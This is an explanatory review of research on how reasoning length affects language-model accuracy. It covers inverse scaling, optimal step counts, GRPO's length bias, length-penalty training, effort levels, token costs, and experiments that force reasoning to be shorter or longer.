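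Longer reasoning can also lead models to rely on a plausible but misleading pattern. In the grades task, study time has a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades, far higher than any other habit. Claude Opus 4's predictions followed study time fairly closely when it did no reasoning, but depended more on sleep and stress as it reasoned for longer. Almost every model stopped making this mistake when given examples of other students with their grades, so the extra reasoning did harm mainly when the model had no data to check its ideas against.

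A third possibility is that the model finds the right answer and then abandons it. Caldarella and colleagues tested for this by cutting off the reasoning after every step and making the model answer immediately. On the AIME 2025 problems, Qwen3 scored 25.0% with no reasoning and 58.3% with its usual amount. Stopping each attempt at its first correct answer would have raised the score to 91.7%. So in a third of its attempts, Qwen3 had a correct answer at some point but finished with a wrong one.

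Those 33 lost points resemble a high pass@k score, because the ideal stopping rule gets a new chance at every step and needs the answer key to identify a correct answer. On a question with four options, a model that guessed at random at five separate points would be right at least once 76% of the time. Guessing can't explain the AIME result, since AIME answers are whole numbers up to 999. Caldarella and colleagues also found in tests with images that models lost correct answers more often on open questions than on multiple-choice ones. Still, a model may mention the right number in passing without a good reason for choosing it.

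Practical stopping rules did much worse than the ideal one. In the tests with images, Caldarella and colleagues stopped the reasoning once the model's answer had stayed the same for five steps. This halved the length, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%, and the share of attempts that lost a correct answer rose from 10% to 18%. The discarded reasoning therefore raised accuracy by about two points on average, though it sometimes did harm.

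Caldarella and colleagues had another model classify 4,842 attempts in which a model had reached a correct answer and then abandoned it. The classifier labeled most of the errors as faulty logic or misread images, and few as arithmetic mistakes. In one case, a model correctly answered that krill would become scarcer if gulls disappeared from a food web, then switched its answer to herring, although by its own explanation herring would increase.

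Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, report that beyond about 7,000 tokens, more answers change from right to wrong than from wrong to right. They made R1-32B reason for up to 16,000 tokens on 60 competition problems by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. But their figures are inconsistent. Between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens they count 61 changes for the worse and 43 for the better, which should have lowered accuracy, yet accuracy rose from 53.8% to 54.9%. Accuracy peaked at 55.8% at 12,000 tokens and then fell by the equivalent of about half a problem, so the accuracy figures are better evidence that the extra tokens were useless than that they were harmful.

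### Why there can be an optimal length

Long reasoning can also fail without any distraction or change of mind, simply because each step might contain a mistake. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, show how this produces an optimal length. Suppose a model has to carry out T additions and divides them equally among N steps. In each step it first has to set up the next part of the problem correctly, which goes wrong with probability σ. It then has to do the calculation. If M is the largest number of additions that the model can attempt in one step, Wu and colleagues take the chance of a calculation error to be T/(NM), the share of that capacity in use. The final answer is right only if every step is right. Leaving out a constant factor, accuracy is

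A(N) = [(1 − σ) × (1 − T/(NM))]^N.

Take 20 additions, a capacity of 40 and a 1% chance of a set-up error.

| Steps | Calculation error per step | All calculations right | All set-ups right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.0% | 99.0% | 49.5% |
| 2 | 25% | 56.3% | 98.0% | 55.1% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 58.6% | 96.1% | 56.3% |
| 10 | 5% | 59.9% | 90.4% | 54.1% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 60.3% | 81.8% | 49.3% |
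| 50 | 1% | 60.5% | 60.5% | 36.6% |

Smaller steps make each calculation easier, but the chance of getting all of them right levels off just below 61%. The chance of getting every set-up right keeps falling towards zero as steps are added. Accuracy therefore peaks at four steps and then declines.

To find the peak for any values, write x for the calculation error per step, T/(NM), so that N = T/(Mx). The logarithm of accuracy is then

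ln A = (T/M) × [ln(1 − σ) + ln(1 − x)] / x.

At the peak, the derivative with respect to x is zero, which gives

x/(1 − x) + ln(1 − x) = −ln(1 − σ).

For small errors the left side is about x²/2 and the right side about σ, so x is about √(2σ) and the best number of steps is

N* ≈ T / (M√(2σ)).

The approximation gives 3.5 steps for the example, and the exact equation gives 3.9. If the model's capacity doubles to 80, the best length halves to about two steps and accuracy rises to 75%. Harder tasks need more steps, but if σ grows in proportion to T, as Wu and colleagues assume, the best length grows more slowly than the difficulty.

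Their experiments show the same pattern. Small transformers trained on sums with 24 additions were right 96% of the time when they used 5 steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. On hard competition problems, the best length was 14 steps for the smallest Qwen2.5 model they tested (1.5 billion parameters) and 4 steps for the largest (72 billion). *Critical Thinking* (2025) also found that accuracy peaks at some length in a range of logic and tracking tasks. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) uses a separate theory and also predicts that optimal lengths are shorter for more capable models.

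Researchers disagree about where the errors come from. Wu and colleagues tie the error rate to the difficulty of each step, while *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes the errors to the limited capacity of a model's attention, the mechanism it uses to draw on earlier text.

The formula also assumes that mistakes are never corrected, so one mistake ruins the answer and a further step can only add risk. But reasoning models spend many of their tokens checking and correcting earlier work, which raises accuracy when it fixes more mistakes than it introduces. The theory therefore explains why splitting a calculation too finely does harm, but it can't be used to work out how much checking is too much.

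### Artificial tasks and replaced models

Defenders of long reasoning reply that critics built their tasks to produce the effect. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* says that its tasks were constructed so that longer reasoning would do harm, and it lists the artificiality of most of them as a limitation. Few users would require a model to use its whole token budget to count two pieces of fruit. The paper found no such drop in accuracy on four standard arithmetic benchmarks, one of which was designed to distract models with irrelevant details, and little on older tasks where larger models do worse than small ones.

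The reply is a good argument against the claim that long reasoning usually does damage, but it doesn't defend the claim that more tokens always help, which a few clear counterexamples are enough to refute. The effect also didn't depend entirely on the forceful prompt. The Claude models still got worse at counting problems with irrelevant mathematics when the researchers told them they needn't use the whole budget. Real prompts often contain irrelevant material too, such as documents a search tool returned by mistake.

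It is unclear whether the damage persists in current models. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced all six of their models in that test, and QwQ-32B-Preview and the original DeepSeek-R1 are also long out of date. Most of the 2026 studies use small open models, some first released in early 2025. No one seems to have published a rerun of the inverse-scaling tasks on models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

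*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) tested a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.5, and found that its accuracy fell by 3.7% when it answered by a vote among several parallel attempts. This doesn't show how a longer single attempt would affect accuracy. The closest evidence on newer models is McFadyen and colleagues' HealthBench result, in which models often made good answers worse, but it comes from long runs with repeated submissions.

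## The case that better training removes much of the cost of using fewer tokens

Supporters of a third view accept that each model has its own accuracy–token curve and may lose accuracy when it writes less, but they argue that training can move the curve so that a later model reaches the old score with fewer tokens. In the invented example, training would aim to turn model A, which needed 10,000 tokens to score 75%, into something like model B, which needed 3,000. A later model that gives short, accurate answers doesn't prove this by itself, because the original may have been needlessly wordy, or the test may have cut off the original's answers.

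### A training formula that lengthens answers

Most reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, software marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the tokens in right attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, its responses grew steadily longer, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to check and correct itself. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) argues that part of the growth may come from a flaw in the training formula.

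The formula belongs to a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Take a group of G attempts at one problem, where attempt i earns a reward Rᵢ (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and is Lᵢ tokens long. GRPO gives every token in the attempt the same score, the advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R).

Leaving out a limit on the size of each update, training then raises the value of

J = (1/G) × Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) × Σₜ ρᵢₜAᵢ,

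where ρᵢₜ is the new probability of token t in attempt i divided by its old probability. The flaw is the division by Lᵢ. Suppose the model makes four attempts, two right and two wrong.

| Attempt | Length | Advantage | Push on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.0010 |
| Right | 5,000 tokens | +1 | +0.0002 |
| Wrong | 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.0010 |
| Wrong | 5,000 tokens | −1 | −0.0002 |

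When one wrong attempt is five times as long as another, GRPO training discourages each of its tokens only a fifth as strongly, so wrong answers tend to get longer. Among right answers, training favors short ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that GRPO tends to shorten responses when it trains only on right attempts and to lengthen them when it trains only on wrong ones.

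Liu and colleagues' corrected version, "Dr. GRPO", drops the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. Every token in the example then gets a push of +0.5 or −0.5, however long the attempt. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with each version. With both, responses got longer as the model improved, so some of the growth probably does come with better reasoning. But only with GRPO did they keep getting longer after improvement had slowed. On five benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO was about as accurate as the one trained with GRPO, and its wrong answers were much shorter.

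Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of an older method, PPO, and found the same division in all of them, even though PPO's published formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every block of text has the same length and the division does no harm. They also found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek trained to produce R1-Zero, wrote "wait" and "aha" before any reinforcement learning, and that more of this self-reflection in R1-Zero didn't necessarily mean higher accuracy.

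### Charging the model for length

Correcting the formula removes a reason to write more, but it gives the model no reason to write less. A developer can supply one by subtracting a penalty for length from the reward. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, did this with a target that the user can set. They took a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, added "Think for n tokens" to each training problem, with n drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and used the reward

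r = c − α × |n − L|,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the length of the response and α is 0.0003. They then trained a second version, L1-Max, which treats n as a maximum:

r = c × clip(α × (n − L) + 0.5, 0, 1).

The "clip" function keeps the value between 0 and 1. The table gives both rewards for a target of 2,000 tokens and α = 0.0003.

| Attempt | Reward with an exact target | Reward with a maximum |
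|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,000 tokens | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Right, 2,000 tokens | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Right, 3,000 tokens | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Right, 4,000 tokens | 0.4 | 0 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.3 | 0 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 0 | 0 |

The exact target penalizes a right answer for being short. The maximum avoids this, but a right answer that exceeds the limit by 1,667 tokens or more gets no reward, the same as a wrong one. A model trained on such a reward has no incentive to finish a problem that needs far more tokens than the limit.

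A small length penalty can also have a large effect under GRPO. Suppose the model answers a problem correctly twice, once at the exact target length and once 100 tokens off, and earns rewards of 1.00 and 0.97. GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for a right and a wrong attempt. On problems that the model always solves, it therefore learns only about length.

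On mathematics, L1's average length came within about 3% of the target, though the error was 20% to 40% on other subjects. L1-Max scored as well as the same model trained with a 4,000-token limit and no targets, and L1 with exact targets scored about 1% lower. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 points higher than the cruder method of inserting an end-of-reasoning marker when the budget runs out. Much of the performance a model loses when software cuts its reasoning short therefore comes from the interruption, and a model trained to plan for a short answer can avoid that loss.

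L1 didn't outperform the original model when that model could use its full 24,000 tokens. Aggarwal and Welleck expect that training with a longer limit would close the gap, but they lacked the computing power to try it. Developers have since used the method with longer limits. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a Korean model trained on both of L1's rewards, with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

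### How developers train effort levels

Choosing an effort level is simple for the user, but the training behind it can be elaborate. Qwen3-32B has a thinking mode that users turn on or off, and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models have low, medium and high modes. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, counts five or six settings for each of the three sizes of GPT-5.6.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained two open models, Flash with 284 billion parameters and Pro with 1.6 trillion, to work at different effort levels. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models by reinforcement learning, with a different length penalty and context size for each effort level. The specialists for max effort had a weaker penalty and a larger context. DeepSeek then distilled the specialists into one model, which learned to imitate them on text it wrote itself. At max effort, the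 software also adds an instruction to the prompt containing the words "absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted". The prompt for the later DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reproduced in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026), gives the effort as a number from 1 to 100.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, used a similar recipe for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Independent research notes titled *Kimi K3* describe nine experts, one for each combination of subject area and effort level, which a final distillation merges. Moonshot AI announced the model with max effort as the default and promised low and high levels in later updates (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*, 2026).

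Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, reads its effort level from a system message, an instruction placed before the user's text. According to *inkling architecture benchmark notes*, the lab penalized each token during training. On a demo page by akhaliq, the effort scale runs continuously from 0.2 to 0.99.

DeepSeek-V4 is trained separately for low effort, so the performance gap between its effort levels depends on how well DeepSeek trained it to give short answers, as well as on how much the extra tokens help. If a developer neglected the low setting, performance would rise steeply with token use, and the extra tokens would look more valuable than they would with better training.

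### Removing only the useless tokens

An ordinary length penalty penalizes crucial steps and pointless repetition alike. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, try to tell them apart using the probability the model assigned to each token. To score a token, they take the logarithm of its probability, subtract the average for the response and divide by the standard deviation. They classify high-scoring stretches of text as core reasoning and the rest as redundant. In one response, the model wrote "Wait" at token 54, with a score of 0.47, and identified an error in its reading of the problem. It wrote "Wait" again at token 1,273, with a score of −4.13, and used about 700 tokens to reopen a step it had already confirmed.

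They built this score into GRPO in two ways. Selective anchoring changes the part of the formula that keeps a model close to its earlier behavior. It preserves the core tokens and discourages the redundant ones once a response exceeds its budget. Reward shaping raises the advantage of core tokens in correct answers and lowers that of redundant tokens when the answer is too long. The table gives average accuracy and token counts on four sets of competition math problems.

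| Model | Before | Selective anchoring | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40.7%, 5,890 tokens | 42.3%, 2,023 tokens | 36.3%, 1,806 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 59.6%, 4,741 tokens | 56.1%, 1,698 tokens | 55.9%, 1,993 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.4%, 6,132 tokens | 61.0%, 1,886 tokens | 62.3%, 2,026 tokens |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning (4B) | 59.6%, 5,515 tokens | 62.0%, 2,919 tokens | 62.6%, 2,992 tokens |
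| Qwen3-8B | 61.9%, 6,252 tokens | 62.7%, 1,476 tokens | 68.3%, 2,313 tokens |

Token use fell by 46% to 76%. Accuracy rose in five of the ten cases and fell in the other five, by at most 4.4 points. The losses are small relative to the savings, but the accuracy gains may not come from brevity. Ordinary GRPO brought Qwen3-0.6B to the same 42.3% accuracy as selective anchoring, but used more tokens (4,461). For that model, further training of any kind explains the higher score, and selective anchoring only reduced token use.

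The reduction in tokens carried over to other subjects. On four sets of scientific, legal and general questions, Qwen3-4B scored 60.6% using 935 tokens after selective anchoring, compared with 59.6% using 4,401 tokens before.

Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Reasoning Skills*, save tokens without retraining the model. They had models solve 93,000 mathematics problems, and another model condensed each solution into a short card listing when a method applies, what to do and what to avoid. For a new problem, software finds the most relevant card and adds it to the prompt, so the model doesn't have to rediscover the method.

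On 10,000 further problems, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8 Pro wrote 1,411 tokens instead of 3,453, and its accuracy barely changed (94.9% against 95.1%). The open model gpt-oss-120b wrote 22% fewer tokens, and its accuracy stayed at 93.7%. In programming, its accuracy rose from 54.2% to 58.3%, but it wrote slightly more and cost 4.8% more, because the cards lengthened the prompt.

Building the library of cards also uses tokens. If Doubao uses as many tokens on each library problem as on a test problem, the 93,000 solutions would take about 320 million tokens. The cards save about 2,040 tokens per question, so it would take about 157,000 questions to recover that total.

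### Token caps, hard problems and unfamiliar ones

Zeng and colleagues capped answers at 8,192 tokens. Before retraining, Qwen3-8B averaged 7,737 tokens on the AIME 2025 problems, so it probably hit the cap on many of them before answering. The retrained version writes a third as much and can finish, which Zeng and colleagues give as one reason for its higher scores. Caldarella and colleagues measured 58.3% for a Qwen3 model on the same competition, where the capped 8B model scored 33.3%. The two tests may have used different sizes of Qwen3, but the gap suggests that a user who allows long answers could lose accuracy by switching to the retrained version.

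The cap also explains a more surprising claim. The paper reports that Qwen3-8B with selective anchoring beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, by 62.7% to 54.4%, at a matched budget of about 2,000 tokens. Gemini averaged 2,020 tokens on AIME and scored 10%, but *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the model scored 94.7% at high effort on another difficult competition. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to finish within 2,000 tokens beat a much stronger model that was cut off partway through. This result is useful only if the user has such a limit.

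Some of the reported failures of rival methods are also doubtful. On Qwen3-0.6B, the unaltered model scored 40.7%, while DEER, which stops the reasoning early, scored 16.0%, and NoThink, which skips it, scored 10.3%. Both methods scored zero on AMC problems, but DEER scored 13.3% on AIME, which is harder. The zeros therefore more likely come from a fault in the set-up or in how answers were read than from lost ability.

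Zeng and colleagues' own training runs provide better evidence of collapse. When they pushed too hard for short answers, the model began to repeat itself, and its answers grew longer while accuracy collapsed. They also trained a model to imitate shortened solutions. This failed, apparently because the shortening had removed useful self-corrections and the model learned to jump between steps that no longer followed from each other.

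Retraining helped least on the hardest problems. On AIME, the hardest of the four sets, the retrained models did better than the originals in one case out of ten, the same in five and worse in four. The set is small, with 30 problems worth 3.3 points each. The cap also restricted the original models most there.

A small drop in average accuracy can hide a larger drop on hard problems. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) ran gpt-oss-20b on 160 items at low and high effort. Overall accuracy was 82.5% at low effort and 86.3% at high effort. On the third of the items that people found hardest, it was 53.8% and 69.2%, respectively.

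Zhao and colleagues found the same weakness in prompts that ask for brief reasoning or set a token budget. On problems where gpt-oss-120b normally wrote more than 10,000 tokens, these prompts lowered accuracy below the model's usual level. The cards halved the tokens and, on the hardest group, raised accuracy from about 45% to 80%. That rise probably overstates the cards' effect, because the group consists of the problems on which the model wrote the most without a card. Some of them must be problems where it had a bad run and would often do better on a second attempt without any help. However, the brevity prompts also benefited from a second attempt, and they still did worse.

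The cards helped less on unfamiliar problems. The library and the 10,000 test problems had come from the same dataset. When Zhao and colleagues took 7,616 cards from a different source and tested five models on problems from recent competitions, average accuracy changed by between −1.1 and +1.9 points. Token use fell by 5% to 18% for four models and rose by 9% for Gemini 3 Flash. Even on familiar problems, accuracy was lower with a library of 30,000 cards than with no cards, so a wrong or loosely related card can evidently mislead a model.

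The models that Zeng and colleagues retrained have at most 8 billion parameters. Most of the evidence for very large models comes from developers comparing their own releases. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro uses tokens more efficiently than DeepSeek-V3.2 on Humanity's Last Exam, but V4-Pro is also more than twice the size, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to training the model to use fewer tokens.

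### Token use and real prices

Models with similar scores can differ greatly in how many tokens they use. In 2025, Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compared open and closed models on five trivial knowledge questions, six mathematics problems and a few logic puzzles. Open models generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to 10 times as many on the knowledge questions, which every model answered correctly. When asked which continent Brazil is on, DeepSeek-R1-0528 double-checked its answer and generated text about whether the user was doing homework and whether to mention the southern hemisphere. The reasoning of gpt-oss-120b contained only the question and the answer.

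On one AIME problem about apple trees, the two models averaged 3,104 and 268 reasoning tokens. The shorter reasoning used clipped phrases and little formatting, and it included fewer checks of the result. The test is small, and Nous Research left out harder problems on which some models would have exceeded 30,000 tokens. But it shows that much of the wordiness in open models of that time came from their training, since another developer's model used far fewer tokens on the same problem. Methods that remove two-thirds of the tokens from a Qwen3 model's reasoning may be making reductions that OpenAI had already made.

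A model with a higher price per token can still cost less to use if it generates fewer tokens. On the apple-tree problem, gpt-oss-120b would have been the cheaper model even at 11 times the price per token. Nous Research found that closed models often made up for their higher prices on the knowledge questions by using fewer tokens. In mathematics and logic, token counts were closer, and with a few exceptions the model with the higher listed price also cost more to use. Listed prices are therefore most misleading on easy questions, where the wordiest models waste the most tokens.

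Up to 2025, developers' successive closed models produced fewer tokens, while newer versions of DeepSeek and Qwen produced more. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless reports that open models became more efficient between mid-2023 and mid-2025. It measures computation, not tokens, and its score divides average accuracy by the base-10 logarithm of the computation per question, which makes it a poor measure of savings in computation. A model with 60% accuracy and 10¹⁵ operations scores 4.0. Cutting the operations tenfold raises the score to 4.3, but so does raising accuracy to just over 64%, so most of the reported progress could be higher accuracy with the same amount of computation or more.

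In 2026, model makers increasingly advertise equal scores with fewer tokens. According to its demo page, Inkling matches Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on a command-line benchmark with about a third of the tokens. Anthropic makes the same type of claim when it compares Fable 5 at low effort with its older models. Independent tests of newer models by McFadyen and colleagues mostly show the same pattern.

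### A curve that has moved still slopes

Defenders of long reasoning can accept all of this, because a better-trained model can still gain accuracy by using more tokens. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the size of that gain depends on the task. The table gives V4-Pro's accuracy at high effort, with a context of up to 128,000 tokens, and at max effort, with up to 384,000.

| Benchmark | No reasoning | High effort | Max effort |
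|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | 82.9% | 87.1% | 87.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 72.9% | 89.1% | 90.1% |
| HMMT, February 2026 (competition mathematics) | 31.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 7.7% | 34.5% | 37.7% |
| Apex (very hard competition mathematics) | 0.4% | 27.4% | 38.3% |

V4-Pro scores lower at high effort than at max by about a point or less on the first three benchmarks, but by 11 points on Apex, where the smaller V4-Flash at max effort (33.0%) beats V4-Pro at high effort. Longer outputs also helped L1, whose accuracy rose with the logarithm of the length. The rise was about a third less steep than when software cut the same model off, because L1 did much better at short lengths.

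Better training therefore tends to leave extra tokens with little effect on tasks that a model has mastered, while they still improve results on tasks at the edge of its ability. Users have good reason to take on these harder tasks. When a model solves last year's problems with a third of the tokens, users can spend the tokens they save on longer attempts at problems that were out of reach before, and AISI's cyber tests suggest that longer attempts help more with newer models. Total token use can then rise even though each old task takes fewer tokens.

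## Whether length causes errors or hard problems cause length

Supporters of all three views accept that models often write the most when they get the answer wrong. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that wrong answers were significantly longer than right ones in all four combinations of model and dataset tested. But the paper left open whether the extra text causes the errors or whether hard problems cause both. Cutting the extra text should raise accuracy in the first case but could lower it in the second.

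### How pooled results mislead

Suppose a model attempts 100 easy and 100 hard problems twice each, using more tokens on one attempt than on the other.

| Problems | Shorter attempts | Longer attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 2,000 tokens, 90% right | 4,000 tokens, 95% right |
| 100 hard | 8,000 tokens, 30% right | 16,000 tokens, 45% right |

Doubling the length of an attempt raises accuracy by 5 percentage points on easy problems and 15 on hard ones. Yet across all 400 attempts, longer ones are right less often. The 260 right answers average about 5,800 tokens and the 140 wrong ones about 10,600. Attempts of 4,000 tokens or fewer are right 92.5% of the time, and attempts of 8,000 or more only 37.5%. Length looks harmful only because difficulty, a confounder hidden when the attempts are pooled, raises both the length and the error rate.

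Models write more on harder problems. *OckBench* (2025) compared nine settings of OpenAI's reasoning models and found that token use generally rose as the success rate fell. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) found the same in eight open models, including two not specially trained to reason. So a plot of accuracy against length across problems will tend to slope downward even if every extra token helps.

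### Comparing attempts at the same problem

Researchers can control for problem difficulty by comparing a model's answers to the same question, as Hassid and colleagues did. In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. The longest were about twice as long as the shortest but no more accurate overall, and on hard mathematics they were sometimes less accurate. When a model answered a question correctly in some attempts and incorrectly in others, its correct answers were shorter on average, and the gap was widest for the weaker models.

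In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) analyzed 16 attempts per question from each of ten models. They subtracted each question's average length and accuracy from the values for its individual attempts, then correlated the differences. For most models, shorter attempts were still more accurate in both mathematics and science, so differences in difficulty between questions can't fully explain why longer attempts are less accurate.

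*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that accuracy hardly varied with length on easy questions or on the hardest ones. On questions that a model could solve some of the time, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of its correct attempts and fell as attempts got shorter or longer than that.

Even this comparison is flawed, because an early mistake can make an attempt run longer. Suppose a model attempts one problem 100 times, again with invented figures. In 60 attempts it starts well and finishes at 5,000 tokens, with 54 right answers. In the other 40 it misreads the problem, finds an inconsistency, and continues to 15,000 tokens, with 12 right answers. The short attempts are 90% accurate and the long ones 30%. But stopping every attempt at 5,000 tokens would lose the 12 right answers from the long attempts and lower overall accuracy from 66% to 54%.

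There is some direct evidence that attempts run long because the reasoning has already gone wrong. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, used Gemini 3 Pro, with human checks, to mark where a small DeepSeek model's reasoning first became invalid on competition problems. More than 85% of these errors began in the first 30% of the attempt, and most of the extra length of the failed attempts came afterward. The 85% figure is partly a result of that length, since an error at token 3,000 falls in the first 30% only if the attempt runs to at least 10,000 tokens. Still, if the error comes first, the later tokens didn't cause it, although they failed to repair it.

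Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, also tried to remove this second fault. They paired shorter attempts with attempts at the same question that used at least 1.5 times as many tokens, and kept only the pairs that a model judged to follow the same plan. Across all of Qwen3-4B's attempts, length and accuracy correlated at −0.25. Within the matched pairs, the penalty for length almost vanished. On 500 competition problems, the longer attempts of 13 independently trained reasoning models were on average only half a point less accurate. The longer attempts of five models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1 were about two points more accurate.

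In these pairs, extra text that only restated or elaborated made no difference, but checks were more common where the longer attempt won. This suggests that the content of the extra tokens matters more than their number. However, matching by plan also excludes every attempt in which the model used its extra tokens to replace a bad plan with a better one, which may be the most valuable use of long reasoning.

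### Forcing a model to continue

To find out what extra tokens do, researchers have to change the length themselves. The best-known method is budget forcing, which *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, January 2025) introduced. The software shortens the reasoning by inserting the end-of-reasoning marker early, or lengthens it by blocking the marker and usually adding "Wait". In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After "Wait", it reread the question and found the third.

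Muennighoff and colleagues made s1-32B by training an ordinary Qwen model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. Blocking the end of its reasoning several times raised its AIME 2024 score from 50% to 57%, a gain of two of the 30 problems. The gain levelled off after six interruptions, and too many could send the model into repetitive loops. The researchers also compared different added words, blocking the end marker twice each time.

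| Intervention | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Marker blocked, nothing added | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Making the model continue without a prompt word lowered two of the three scores. Adding "Wait" raised two, one by a single AIME problem and the other by four science questions. The word evidently does more than add length, perhaps because it hints that there is a mistake to find. This is a flaw in every experiment that uses "Wait", since nobody can separate the effect of the hint from the effect of the extra tokens.

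In later tests, the gains reversed as reasoning grew longer. *Does Thinking More always Help?* applied the method to three small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. On primary-school problems, one model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. Accuracy also rose and then fell for the other models and problem sets. The tests used caps to make reasoning shorter than a model's normal length and "Wait" to make it longer, so part of the rise came from no longer cutting the model short.

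The paper explains the shape by scatter in the model's answers. In its simplified version, answers lie along a line in a bell curve whose center is a distance d from the ideal answer. The reward is a second bell curve around the ideal. If V is the sum of the two variances, the average reward is

R = exp(−d²/(2V)) / √(2πV).

The average reward rises until V = d² and then falls. With d = 3 and a reward variance of 1, it is 0.030 when the answers have a variance of 1, 0.081 at a variance of 8, and 0.059 at 35. When a model's answers are centered far from the correct one, some variance puts more of them close to it, but too much spreads them too widely. In the smallest model, the measured uncertainty of the answers did grow as the researchers added more "Wait"s.

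The paper therefore calls the early gain an illusion, which goes too far. A user who asks once is better off with an 87.3% chance of a right answer than with 82.2%, whatever the reason for the gain. The formula also gives credit for near misses, while a mathematics problem is marked right or wrong. To measure the later fall, the researchers pushed the model to 16,000 tokens by repeatedly making it continue when it would have stopped at a small fraction of that length. The result is good evidence that forcing small models to continue harms their performance, but weaker evidence about a model that writes 16,000 tokens because the problem requires them.

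Zeng, Cheng and colleagues made five models continue 40 times on 90 AIME problems by adding "Wait" or "Alternatively", whichever the model gave a higher probability. QwQ and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1 got steadily worse. Two larger versions of R1 and another open model, LIMO, improved at first and then fluctuated. No model corrected more than 10% of its wrong answers. When wrong, the two larger versions of R1 kept the same answer at least 70% of the time. QwQ and the smallest R1 changed right answers to wrong more often than the reverse.

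Those 40 continuations all came after the model had settled on an answer, so they measure how well it revises. That may differ from how well it would do if it reasoned longer before its first answer.

### Cutting reasoning short

Cutting a model's reasoning short has a larger and more consistent effect on accuracy than extending it. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) concludes that s1's accuracy rose with reasoning length mainly, and perhaps only, because capping the length lowered accuracy. Appending "Wait" to make the model reason longer gave erratic results, with a gain at the fourth "Wait" and a loss at the fifth.

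A token cap can lower a model's score by stopping it before it has reasoned enough, or before it can state an answer it already has. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects in Qwen3.5-4B. With a cap of 4,000 tokens, 96% of the model's responses to GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, were unfinished and counted as wrong. When software closed the reasoning at the cap and prompted for an answer, accuracy rose by 56 points. Most of the apparent loss in accuracy from the small cap therefore came from missing answers rather than too little reasoning.

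On AIME, the same prompt added only 9 points, bringing the score to about 9%. With up to 64,000 tokens, the model scored 79%. The model and the problems are the same in both cases, and the model has to answer at either length, so neither difficulty nor an early mistake can explain the gap. For this model on hard mathematics, raising the limit from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens added about 70 points.

Interrupting a model's reasoning exaggerates the loss from using fewer tokens, as Aggarwal and Welleck found with L1. Zavidnyi and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B, which normally writes about 27,000 tokens on AIME, with a 4,000-token limit. It then scored about 35% at that length, but it could no longer make use of a higher limit. When allowed 64,000 tokens, it wrote 5,000 on average and scored 30 points below the original model. Adding "Wait" up to four times didn't raise its AIME score.

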